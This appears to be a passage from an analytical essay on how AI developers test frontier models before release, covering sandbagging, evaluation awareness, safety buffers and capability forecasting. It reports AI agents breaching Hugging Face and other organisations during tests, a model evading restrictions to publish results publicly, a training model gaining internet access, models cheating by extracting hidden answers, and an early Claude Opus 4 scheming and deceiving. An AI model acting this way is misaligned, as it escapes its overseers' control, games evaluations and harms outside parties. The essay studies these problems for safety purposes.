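All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can during testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models were starting to cheat more in evaluations and to recognize when they were being evaluated. Evaluators then have to work out how a model that recognizes an evaluation would behave outside it.

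Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the safe side. It is more dangerous if a model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart raised this in 2024 as something a model with bad goals might do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the research areas for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was recommending that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this.

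The company takes the problem more seriously than it used to. But a model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily lower its score deliberately, and neither Chan's remarks nor OpenAI's advice includes a figure for how much ability models have hidden in practice by sandbagging.

Evaluators can train the model on the dangerous task, which may show what it can do even if it had been holding back. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where humans can supply examples, such as known software vulnerabilities. It won't reveal a new kind of attack that no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

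Sandbagging probably weakens direct testing more than it weakens the buffer strategy. Recognising a test is an ability, and if newer models are better at it, the older model's score is more trustworthy. In the 100-point example, suppose the older model scored 80, and the release candidate would score 97 if it tried but holds back and also scores 80. That is below the direct test's limit of 88, so the developer clears a model that is probably over the danger threshold once the elicitation gap is included. Under the buffer strategy, the developer would not have cleared it, because the older model's 80 is above the alert threshold of 71.

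But this developer would then test the release candidate directly, and it would pass. The older model's score can still serve as a check. The developer expected a gain of 10 points and saw none. Given the earlier figures for uncertainty in growth and measurement, a successor that wasn't sandbagging would score 80 or less only about 6 percent of the time. That is a good reason to train the model on the task and test it again before accepting the result, though it doesn't prove sandbagging.

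Models that deliberately underperform on tests can eventually undermine the buffer strategy too. Developers estimate how fast capabilities are growing by comparing the scores of successive models. If the latest models underperform, growth looks slower than it is, and developers will set the next buffer too small.

An older model is less useful for testing behaviour. Evaluators can stage an opportunity to misbehave, called a honeypot, and see whether the model takes it. Misbehaviour is informative, but a model that doesn't misbehave may be well behaved or may have recognised the test. Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out, and that the company measures this during training as well as before deployment.

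### Harm before there is a release candidate

Even a perfect test of the release candidate can't prevent harm that happens before the test, as METR argued in January 2025. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, unlike a car, for which testing before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the people who will use it. METR pointed out that a model could be stolen or that employees could misuse it in secret. AI agents with goals that their developer never intended could also sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company, possibly even during training.

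METR compared this to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses the result. It wanted companies to test earlier, forecast what future models will be able to do, and avoid building models that their protections can't handle.

At the time, the danger from a model's own actions was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported that they did this autonomously during safety testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

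On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real systems during evaluations (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and that the earliest took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

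In these cases the test itself was dangerous. To measure hacking ability properly, evaluators need a capable model that doesn't refuse, and they have to give it tools and a goal. Even to find out whether the model can break out of a test environment, they have to put it in one. A developer should therefore have some idea whether the model can break out before the test starts, when it can only have tested earlier models.

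Less serious incidents can also be hard to undo. The long-running model that spent an hour getting past its restrictions did so to publish its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission to the public contest there, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In this case, the model leaked a harmless improvement in training a small language model.

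Incidents of this kind can also stop the tests. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then let workloads resume one by one as it assessed them. In August, many workloads involving Astra, its most capable line of models, were still on hold pending a move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave safety work priority in that move. Even so, a company can lack a safe enough place to test its most capable model.

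In a second breach, on 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It later built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. This system limits the damage only after a model has misbehaved and someone has noticed.

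### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making part of the safety decision earlier, during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular context of use. Such reports are common in aviation and nuclear power.

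A model that is safe enough to train in a sealed environment may not be safe enough for staff to use, let alone the public. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave internal and external deployment to other rules.

The case would have to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the company's plan for reviewing the case in more detail. Another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be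 ready to pause all the training that depends on the case.

These rules would force the developer to state its assumptions early, when stopping is easier than just before a launch. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Its own executives would decide whether its arguments were good enough, although the guidelines call for giving auditors access. thezvi thought the proposal would be far better than current practice if OpenAI implemented all of it, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

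A safety case for training can't rest on tests of the release candidate, which doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to argue from models it already has. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. The September guidelines also recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the company's test environments so that staff can find and close the gaps.

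Both are useful, and both require inferring what a stronger model will do from what a weaker one does. Even if a checkpoint can't break out of a test environment, the finished model might, especially if it is more persistent, as OpenAI's long-running model was. The developer therefore needs a safety margin for containment as well as for capability. For example, it could let a checkpoint attack the environment with more time and information than the finished model will have, and continue training only if the checkpoint fails to break out.

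Some measurements carry much less risk. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI suggested basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, much like the loss that Anthropic planned to track. A developer can calculate it for any checkpoint without giving the model tools or letting it act, so the model can't break out during the test. But like loss, perplexity misses abilities gained in post-training. To test for them, the developer still has to let some version of the model act, and an early checkpoint is the safest one to start with.

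## Has there been time to test the final model?

OpenAI's record is the easiest to follow, because its staff have talked to reporters and its system cards often name the version used in each test. In 2024 and 2025, the company sometimes rushed its tests of the final model, and sometimes tested a near-final version and applied the results to the model it released.

### GPT-4o in one week

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

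An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. Staff had expected the model to pass, and the story doesn't describe any dangerous ability that the tests missed.

The team had prepared for the rush. In the weeks before the launch it held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be on call, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, to expect little time for its review. Preparation like this gets results sooner once the model arrives, but it doesn't leave time to investigate an odd result, fix a broken tool or train the model on the dangerous task.

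In April the preparedness team had also agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because the earlier version needed no safety buffer, since users would get the same model that the team had tested, and because leaders could reject the newer version without cancelling the launch. But it depended on the hurried tests finding any problem before launch. If a problem took two weeks to find, the newer version would already have been public.

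### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. Many staff thought the September model wasn't ready, Fortune (2024) reported, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to launch it anyway. For the December release, as described earlier, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint. Stein-Perlman wrote that this checkpoint had performed worse than o1-preview on some of them. The scores in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirm this:

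| Test | o1-preview | o1, near-final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking exercises, college level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking exercises, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| Machine-learning competitions, at least a bronze medal within ten attempts | 37% | 24% |
| Fixing reported faults in real software | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 36% | 33–34% |

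In each hacking exercise, the model had twelve attempts to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. There were just over a hundred exercises across all three levels, so the drop from 25 to 13 percent may amount to only a few exercises. The checkpoint did about as well as o1-preview at fixing software, and slightly better on open-ended questions about practical laboratory knowledge. It fell furthest behind in the hacking exercises and machine-learning competitions, which require many steps with tools.

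OpenAI attributed the gap in hacking scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The later changes that OpenAI called incremental included better instruction following, so they addressed the weakness it had blamed for the low scores.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon made the same connection in remarks that thezvi quotes. Roon said the dangerous-capability tests had used a checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way. Roon defended the choice on the grounds that these tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its best performance. This would be a good defence if OpenAI had stated how much higher the released model might score and shown that it would still be safe, but the card contains no such estimate.

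The released o1 was probably not dangerous by OpenAI's standards. The company rated the checkpoint "low" risk for hacking and autonomy and "medium" for persuasion and for chemical and biological weapons. thezvi suspected that o1 deserved a medium rating in more areas, but would have been surprised by a "high". OpenAI's rules would have permitted the release even if thezvi was right.

Other results suggest that the tests had problems besides the choice of checkpoint. In one exercise, the models had to order synthetic DNA through a web browser. GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, scored 100 percent and o1 scored zero. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It seems unlikely that o1 lacked an ability that GPT-4 Turbo had. The tools may have suited GPT-4 Turbo better, or o1's safety training may have interfered.

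METR had similar trouble with an earlier checkpoint of o1 that OpenAI gave it. With METR's basic supporting software, the checkpoint seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the software slightly, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step, it beat the best public model using the basic software and performed about as well as humans given two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70 percent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. OpenAI hadn't told METR which tool formats the model had trained on.

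thezvi guessed from these strong results that METR must have had the finished o1, but the system card states that it had an earlier checkpoint. thezvi also believed that OpenAI had run its refusal and jailbreak tests on an old version, although the web version of the card says it ran them on the December release. The PDF mentions that the danger tests used a "near-final" model in a single sentence before the results, and thezvi noticed the problem only after drafting a long review. If a careful reader can be this confused, a developer should print the version beside every score.

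### From six months to a few days

OpenAI was more careful with its next reasoning model, o3-mini, in January 2025. The *o3-mini System Card* says that the near-final checkpoint was used only for attacks by human testers and for two persuasion experiments with human participants. OpenAI ran every other evaluation on the version it launched. As with o1, it judged that the results from the tests involving people still applied after small later changes. This claim is more believable than it was for o1, because the other tests could have revealed a large jump in capability in the final version. Those tests were also easier to repeat because they didn't require recruiting people again.

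Outside testers had less time and access. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. That was little time, given that METR had needed to rework its software before it could get sensible results from o1.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests had become less thorough. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automating its tests had saved time.

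Automation saves time on existing tests but helps less with discovering what to test for. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a reposted article, cites the same report as saying that testers found GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. A one-week test would have missed them. Evaluators now know more about where to look, so two months isn't a fair minimum for every later model. But a new kind of ability could still take people a long time to find, and the automated tests may not cover it.

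The report also criticised OpenAI for testing less capable models more thoroughly than new ones. OpenAI had committed to testing models after extra training on a dangerous task. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older models, and The Decoder notes that the o3-mini card gives such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. The o1 card reports that a specially trained GPT-4o succeeded 10 percent of the time at a task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Every version of o1 scored zero without such training, but these results don't show how well o1 would have done with it.

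One commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* was on a team that helped start this kind of testing in 2022. The commenter warned colleagues then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless extra training became an important part of them, and everyone agreed that it eventually would. The warning is too harsh for a model far below the danger threshold, where even a weak test can be informative. But for a model close to the threshold, a low score without the extra training can give false reassurance.

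OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, later that month. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* placed both below its "High" threshold in all three areas it tracked. METR had also tested both models. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR said it had worked in a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. It added that testing before deployment wasn't enough to manage risk on its own. These limits make METR's results weak support for OpenAI's ratings, though nothing METR said contradicts them.

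Outside testers told Axios that time was still short in 2026. The tested model and the product also still differed. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Fortune (2026) reported that its published benchmark scores were achieved under the best possible conditions and might differ slightly from what most ChatGPT users would get. A disclaimer described the scores as "the maximum at any effort". Some experts wondered whether the company had improved them by rerunning tests under different conditions.

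Those were scores for a launch announcement, where inflated results make the company look good. In a dangerous-capability test, reporting the highest score at any effort setting would be prudent, because an attacker can choose the settings too. OpenAI's tests of o1 were instead biased toward low scores, because they used a version that was worse at following instructions than the one users received.

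Late tests can still change a decision, as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

### When the checkpoint looks worse than the final model

An early version of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) looked more alarming than the final one. Anthropic had given the early version to Apollo Research to test for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the developer or user. It schemed and deceived so often in these tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and said that the problem had largely come from the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, and that further training had mostly fixed it before release.

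If Anthropic had assumed that Apollo's result applied to the final model, it might have held back a model that no longer had the problem. But Apollo's result also can't show that the later training worked. To find out, Anthropic needed to test the released version, including with tests that gave the model no obvious sign that it was being evaluated.

OpenAI was measuring o1's capability, and testing an earlier checkpoint will tend to understate what the final model can do. Apollo was measuring Opus 4's behaviour, which later training can make better or worse. An early warning about behaviour is worth acting on, because at worst the developer spends time on a problem it has already fixed. A clean early result is much less informative, since a later round of reinforcement learning could introduce the problem.

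### An old score against a new model's limit

A developer that tests a near-final checkpoint and judges it by the limit meant for the finished model isn't properly following either strategy. It hasn't tested the finished model, and it has left no safety buffer to cover how that model might differ from the checkpoint.

In the earlier 100-point example, a developer that accepts a 1 percent risk can release a model that scores up to 88 when tested directly. If the developer applies that limit to an older model that scores exactly 88, the successor has about a 70 percent chance of being over the danger threshold. The successor's expected ability is 103, after adding 10 points for growth and 5 for ability that the test missed.

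A near-final checkpoint will improve less before release. If the last stage of training adds 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the checkpoint scores 88, the released model has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous. That is far better than 70 percent, but eight times the 1 percent the developer said it would accept. To get back to 1 percent, the developer has to lower the limit to a little under 85.

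| What the developer tested | Risk if it scores 88 | Highest score that keeps the risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The release candidate | 1% | 88 |
| A near-final checkpoint | 8% | just under 85 |
| An older model | 70% | 71 |

If late checkpoints are nearly identical to final models, as OpenAI told the Financial Times, the buffer can be small and may not affect the decision at all. A checkpoint that scores 40 on this test is far enough below all three limits that the last 2 points of growth wouldn't change the decision.

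The best argument for OpenAI's decision on o1 is that its checkpoint solved only 13 percent of the professional hacking exercises, and a modest improvement in following instructions may not have brought it close to a dangerous level. But OpenAI rated the model by expert judgement and published neither a score limit nor an estimate of the later gain, so readers can't check how far the final model was from that level. This omission does little harm when a model is far from dangerous, but it becomes serious as scores approach the limit.

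### What would show that two versions are nearly identical?

OpenAI said it carried over the o1 results because the base model was the same and the later changes were incremental. This is relevant, but it describes how OpenAI made the model, not how the model performs. A little training can make a large difference if it fixes the one weakness that was causing a model to fail. For example, a model that often misformats its tool commands may fail most long tasks, however much it knows.

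The most direct evidence would come from running the same automated tests on both versions and publishing both sets of scores. OpenAI nearly had this for o1-preview. It first judged the model on a near-final checkpoint, then used results from the released version when it compared o1-preview with o1. But OpenAI updated its method for the hacking tests in between, so a reader can't tell how much of any difference in the hacking scores came from changes to the model in the last stage of training.

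Two versions can score similarly on a small test and still differ substantially. If each attempts 100 independent tasks and succeeds at half of them, the true difference could still be as large as 14 percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 tasks each, it could be about 4 points. Running both versions several times on the same tasks would also narrow the range, because differences in task difficulty would no longer affect the comparison. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference it can tolerate, and show that the true difference is smaller.

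A comparison of the model before and after the last stage of training should also concentrate on abilities that this stage was likely to change. If it improved instruction following, scores on a multiple-choice biology exam could stay the same while scores on a long hacking task changed greatly. The o1 results fit this pattern. The checkpoint was close to o1-preview on short biology questions and well behind it on tasks that required many steps of tool use.

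A developer can also try to fix the checkpoint's known weakness before testing it. For o1, OpenAI could have given the near-final checkpoint a little extra training in tool formats, or added software to correct badly formed commands. If the checkpoint's hacking score then matched the released model's, the original gap came from poor instruction following, and the corrected checkpoint would be a reasonable stand-in for the final model on that test. If a gap remained, the final training had probably added some real ability, and the developer would need a buffer to cover it.

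One successful comparison doesn't prove that the next near-final checkpoint will be as close to the final model. A developer that kept a record over ten releases could calculate the average gain between the near-final checkpoint and the release, and how much that gain varied, which would give some basis for a buffer of 3 or 4 points. The record would not apply to a release trained with a new method in the last stage, so that final model would need its own tests.

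Two versions of a model can have similar capability scores but behave differently, as happened with Claude Opus 4. Developers often adjust refusals, deception and resistance to jailbreaks last, so they should repeat those tests, many of which run automatically, on the version they release. Slow trials with human participants are harder to repeat, which makes it more important to measure how much the model has changed since they took place.

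## How much can capabilities change between one test and the next?

A developer can choose how much compute goes into a training run, but not how capable the resulting model will be. The buffer strategy needs a limit on how much capability can increase between tests. Anthropic planned to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind after every 6x increase. These intervals only help if capability doesn't grow faster than measured compute would suggest. Since 2023, capability has outpaced measured compute in several ways.

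### Cheap improvements after training

Developers can make a model much more capable after they have trained it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as teaching a model to use a search engine, prompting it to reason step by step, and having it write many answers and pick the best. To compare these techniques, the paper converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute the original model would have needed to do equally well on the same test.

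In one case, researchers trained a model to check every step of solutions to maths problems, instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute (200^(8/20)).

Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some were worth more than 20x. The extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run. Under a 6x buffer, an older model just below the alarm is at about 1/6 of the danger level. A 5x technique raises it to about 5/6 of that level, and a 20x technique raises it to more than three times that level. If the developer also increases compute 4x before its next test, the 5x technique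 brings the model to about 3.3 times the danger level.

These figures exaggerate the problem in some respects. Many techniques help with only one kind of task. Training a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900x on a test of following instructions and nothing on many other language tests. A figure may also be large because extra compute barely helps on that test. If 200 times the compute had added 10 points instead of 20 in the maths example, the same 8-point gain would count as 69x. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns.

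The older model's test results already reflect any technique that its evaluators used, so only techniques invented or improved after the test add to growth. The survey therefore indicates how large a new technique's effect can be, but not how many new techniques will appear in three months.

Some capabilities can improve without further training. Davidson and colleagues describe AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and submits a few of them. A small version that wrote a million candidates beat a version that used about 100 times as much training compute but wrote only a thousand. A rule based only on training compute would not account for this gain.

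Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer to cover later improvements. They said the buffer could be smaller if the developer monitored customers and stopped anyone building a dangerous enhancement. Such monitoring works when customers use the model through the company's own service, but not when someone has stolen the model's weights.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for less advanced developers, calls for a full evaluation after a 4x increase in effective compute and at least every six months. It cites the survey by Davidson and colleagues to explain the six-month rule.

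### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI's move to reasoning models in 2024 brought the kind of jump in capabilities that a compute rule can miss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8, and o1-preview, from September 2024, scores 135.9.

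OpenAI's models gained 3 points in 14 months and then 7.1 points in four months. A developer that extrapolated from the first period would have expected a gain of less than 1 point in the second, about an eighth of the actual gain.

Whether a compute-based rule would have required a new test depends on how the developer measured compute. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model. Suppose OpenAI started from a base model much like GPT-4o's and the reasoning training added 10 percent to the total. Raw compute would then have grown by a factor of 1.1, well short of the 2x threshold in OpenAI's first policy, let alone a threshold of 4x or 6x. Measuring loss might not have revealed the gain either, as can happen with any post-training.

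If the developer had instead converted benchmark scores into equivalent compute, as Davidson and colleagues did, the jump could have triggered the rule. The developer would need scores from the new model first, but general benchmarks are quick to run. It could run them on every new checkpoint and start the slow dangerous-capability tests when the scores rise more than planned.

A rule requiring a test every three months would have required one in August 2024, before o1-preview came out, regardless of any change in compute. But the rule only ensures that tests take place. The safety buffer still has to cover all the progress the developer can make in the three months before the next test.

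### What six months of growth looks like

A developer can also estimate how fast capabilities grow without separating the effects of compute and better methods. METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is convenient for this because it has followed a fairly regular trend.

Estimates of that trend differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

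Suppose a developer tests every six months and considers a model dangerous once its horizon reaches 40 hours. To find the alert threshold, it divides 40 hours by the factor by which it expects the horizon to grow before the next test. This threshold accounts only for growth, not for measurement error or abilities the test missed.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
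| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.9x | 21 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.6x | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8x | 14 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 4.1x | 10 hours |

If the developer sets the alert threshold at 14 hours and the horizon turns out to double every 89 days, a model just below the threshold could have a successor with a horizon of 58 hours. This increase is in task length, so it can't be compared directly with the 4x and 6x limits on effective compute.

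The growth rate is uncertain even within a single trend. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of 2.2x to 3.3x in six months. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days over the same period. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the estimated growth depends partly on which tasks the evaluators included.

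Growth from one model to the next is even harder to measure. In METR's January 2026 figures, which it later corrected slightly, Claude Opus 4 had a time horizon of 101 minutes (confidence interval 58 to 170), and Claude Opus 4.5, released six months later, had one of 320 minutes (170 to 729). These estimates imply growth of 3.2x, but if their errors were independent, the true growth could have been between about 1.3x and 8x. The real range is somewhat narrower because, as METR (2026) notes, models' results on the same tasks are correlated.

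### When the test runs out

These tasks no longer measure the strongest models reliably. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. METR (2026) calculated that correcting errors in task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

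Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

A safety buffer helps somewhat here. In the 40-hour example, evaluators can't reliably tell whether a model has reached the danger threshold, but they can tell whether it has reached an alert threshold of 10 or 14 hours, so a model clearly below the alert threshold has passed a meaningful test. Once a developer's older model exceeds 16 hours, though, evaluators can't tell whether its successor will have a horizon of 30 hours or 100.

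*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, reports METR's results from a harder set of tests. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but did worse on tasks where it couldn't. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

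A developer can't assume that a model has the same time horizon in every field. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research. It also found similar exponential trends in several fields, so a developer with too few results in one field might be able to use the growth rate from software. It would still have to measure the model's current horizon in that field.

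Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks these trends overstate progress at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of research task its models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, a buffer based on METR's trend would be larger than necessary for messy work, and the developer would run some unnecessary tests, which is safer than running too few. The buffer is less likely to be too large for hacking, where programs can often check for success, as they can in METR's tasks.

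### Steady averages and sudden jumps

Scores on broad measures have risen more smoothly than scores on individual tests. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer might plan for a rise of about 7 points over six months.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The best score was 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard supporting software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it reached 99.9 percent with a special adapter, but the 62.7 percent score is the fair comparison with March.

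The jump may reflect steady improvement on a test that was too hard to show it. As ability rises, scores on many tests follow an S-shaped curve, staying near zero, then climbing steeply, then leveling off near the top. Researchers can straighten the curve by using the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the odds had grown by the same factor every month between March and September, the score would have been only about 8 percent halfway through and would have gained the other 54 points in the second half.

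On such a curve, the best model in late July would have scored roughly 30 percent, and the ARC Prize Foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent on 24 July. One intermediate result can't establish the curve, but it suggests that progress was less abrupt than the first and last scores make it look.

Even with a steady rate, this isn't a good test for a buffer. If a model were dangerous once it scored 50 percent, the same growth in odds would put the alert threshold six months earlier at about 0.3 percent, or one success in more than 300 attempts. Easier versions of the puzzles, on which the older model scores somewhere in the middle of the range, would work better.

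On hacking tests, too, two models scored substantially above the trend set by earlier ones, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. A developer that had based its safety buffer on that trend would have made it too small for either model.

The institute also ran a simulated attack on a computer network, which one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 runs and a newer checkpoint completed in 6 of 10. With only ten runs each, these results don't establish that the two checkpoints differ in ability. If both really succeeded 45 percent of the time, a gap of three or more successes would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points lower than the older one's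 to 60 points higher.

The evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30 and 60 percent. With only ten runs of each, a developer couldn't use the results to estimate how much its last stage of training adds, and a cautious developer would have to allow for most of that 60 points.

### Forecasts from earlier models

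Researchers can check a forecasting method by using only older models' results to predict those of newer models, then measuring the errors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods this way on 38 models. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly, one from release date and the other from training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score. This measure was based either on the pattern common to many benchmarks or on ratings by users who compared models' answers.

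The table below gives each method's typical error on the best models of their time. The last column shows what would happen in the earlier 100-point example, where the alert threshold was 71, if the developer's growth forecast had that error instead of a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Starting point | Measure of general ability | Typical error | Alert threshold at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Many benchmarks | 8.2 points | 65 |
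| Release date | User ratings | 9.5 points | 62 |
| Training compute | Many benchmarks | 10.5 points | 60 |
| Training compute | None | 11.9 points | 56 |
| Release date | None | 12.5 points | 55 |
| Training compute | User ratings | 19.7 points | 39 |

The date was a better predictor than compute for either measure of general ability. This makes sense if the date reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. The result is also a reason not to base a testing schedule on compute alone, although a developer has more precise compute figures for its own models than these researchers had.

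These forecast errors probably understate the errors a real safety buffer would have to cover. Some test periods lasted only two months, and the benchmarks were mostly questions and short problems. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because their methods relied on models from before reasoning training.

They then forecast how well models would perform as agents, working through many steps with tools. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, to reach 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected the best model to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. These intervals are too wide to set a useful safety buffer for a developer that tests every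 six months.

The software used to elicit a model's abilities made as much difference as several generations of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 percent of the faults in SWE-bench with the researchers' simple software and 62 percent with the best public software. When Pimpale and colleagues assumed simple software, the date by which they forecast that models would fix 90 percent moved from March 2026 to January 2028. A developer that tests its older model with simple software and then releases a new one to users with better software would see almost two years' growth in capabilities at once.

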